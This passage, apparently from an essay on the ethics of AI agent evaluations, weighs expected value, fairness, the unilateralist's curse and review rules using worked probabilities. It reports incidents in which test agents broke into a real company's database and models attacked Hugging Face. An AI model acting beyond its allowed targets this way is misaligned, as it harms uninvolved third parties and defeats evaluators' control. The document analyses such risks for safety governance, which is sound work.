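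One of Anthropic's incidents shows what Hansson's standard adds to expected value. A contractor had invented a company for the agents to attack, and a real company happened to have a website under the same name. When the agents couldn't reach the invented company, they broke into the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. The real company had no more to gain from the test than anybody else, but it suffered the most serious harm. An expected-value calculation counts only the company's loss, regardless of how it came about, whereas by Hansson's standard the evaluators had no right to expose the company to the risk.

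A practical way to apply the fairness rule would be to require evaluators to set aside the expected compensation before they begin. They would need 4.2h for an open series and 0.2h for a filtered one, which would give them a financial reason to choose the filter. Money can't undo some harms, such as the copying of personal data, and the people affected might never find out that they have a claim. But evaluators would at least have to budget for harm to strangers.

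The rules conflict when H is very large. If H is above 400h, expected value favours open access, while precaution and fairness may still count against it. Selgelid argues that science can't settle how much risk people should accept, and that in a democracy such decisions should reflect the public's values. Evaluators could reasonably choose between a sealed and a filtered test themselves, but it is much harder to justify letting them decide alone that the stakes are high enough to put strangers at risk.

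### When any one group can go ahead

In practice, several companies and institutes may be able to run the same experiment, and each makes its own estimate of the risks and benefits. The "curse" described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is that the most optimistic group then decides for everyone, even if all the groups mean well and none is biased.

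In their model, each group's estimate is the experiment's true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the experiment would do more harm than good, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each group then has a 16% chance (p) of wrongly thinking the experiment worthwhile. With n groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

That is about 50% with four groups and 82% with ten. The same applies to publication, since a dangerous method becomes public if even one group releases it.

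Vetoes create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person decides. The next table applies the same model to three judges, with a value of −1 for the bad experiment and +1 for the good one.

| Who decides | Bad experiment goes ahead | Good experiment is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge can approve it | 40% | 0.4% |
| Majority vote | 7% | 7% |
| Any one judge can veto it | 0.4% | 40% |

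OpenAI's rule that any of several leaders can veto a training run works like the last row, so it should stop nearly all the bad runs but also many good ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the veto is better than a majority vote when a wrong approval is more than about five times as harmful as a wrong refusal. That is probably true of an experiment that could start a pandemic, but probably not of a routine experiment in a well-tested sealed environment, where a majority vote or a single competent reviewer would be enough.

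One of the three remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for the groups to share their data and reasoning before deciding, though this is difficult if they are competitors or if the information is itself dangerous. Another is for each group to lower its own estimate, on the assumption that it is the most optimistic. In one version of the model, a group should go ahead only if the experiment looks better than break-even by about half a standard deviation when there are two groups, and by a full one when there are four. This works without communication, so a company could do it while keeping its plans secret.

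The last remedy is for each group to follow a collective decision even if it disagrees, whether that decision comes from a law, an institution or a vote. American biologists did this when they paused recombinant DNA research before the Asilomar conference. A vote limited to groups that can run the experiment may lean towards approval, because a group that thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the means to run it. Bostrom and colleagues therefore mention that the vote could include everyone the experiment would affect.

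These remedies depend on the groups making different mistakes. A vote protects against one unusually optimistic group, but not against a mistake that most of the voters share. AISI says that open internet access and disabled filters had been common practice in testing advanced models, so if evaluators had voted on its test in early July 2026, they might well have approved it. That is another reason to include outsiders, who would at least have asked what the agents could do to them.

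Another objection is that people who defied their colleagues have sometimes done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. Revealing a danger is also different from creating one. An employee may have good reason to expose a company's unsafe test even if most colleagues object, but this doesn't justify running an unsafe test against colleagues' advice.

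### Would strict review leave the field to careless groups?

A strict review restrains only the people who submit to it. If careful evaluators hold back, careless ones may run the same experiments with worse containment, and criminals will ignore the review. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as the models that attacked Hugging Face.

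The events of August 2026 give this objection some support. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its work, but Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary. OpenAI's caution did not bind its closest rival. Caution also uses compute that a less cautious competitor could save, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives an idea of how much.

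But the objection overlooks that a reviewer can choose a safer test instead of simply rejecting the risky one. In the worked example, the reviewer would usually choose the filtered test, which keeps 94% of the open test's benefit and avoids 95% of its incidents. Careful evaluators who accept that decision still learn nearly everything they would have learned from the open test, so they leave very little of the work to others.

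A careful group also does not make a careless one safer by taking the same risk. If a rival is going to run an open test anyway, a second open test adds another 4.2 expected incidents and prevents none of the rival's. The second test helps only if the rival would cancel its own after seeing the results. The careful group would need some reason to expect this, and it could offer the results of a filtered test instead.

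The objection is weaker still for experiments that only a few groups can do. Only OpenAI had the internal research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. If OpenAI had decided not to test it, no careless outsider could have done so instead. The same applies to any experiment on an unreleased model, as long as the developer keeps the weights secure.

Delay is a more serious problem. Suppose the review has a 10% chance of delaying the filtered test's results so long that they can't affect the model's release. The test's expected benefit then falls from 0.17H to about 0.15H, and an unreviewed open test would be better once H exceeded about 150h instead of 400h. A slow review can therefore do damage, especially when the stakes are high. Reviewers can avoid much of the delay by approving a filtered test environment in advance.

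Careful groups can also make caution easier for others by publishing their tested environments, lists of approved sites and monitoring software. A smaller laboratory can then copy these instead of connecting its agents to the open internet for convenience. This would help groups that are careless mainly because they lack time or expertise, though it wouldn't stop a criminal or a company determined to skip precautions. It would also reveal much less to attackers than publishing the methods used to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities.
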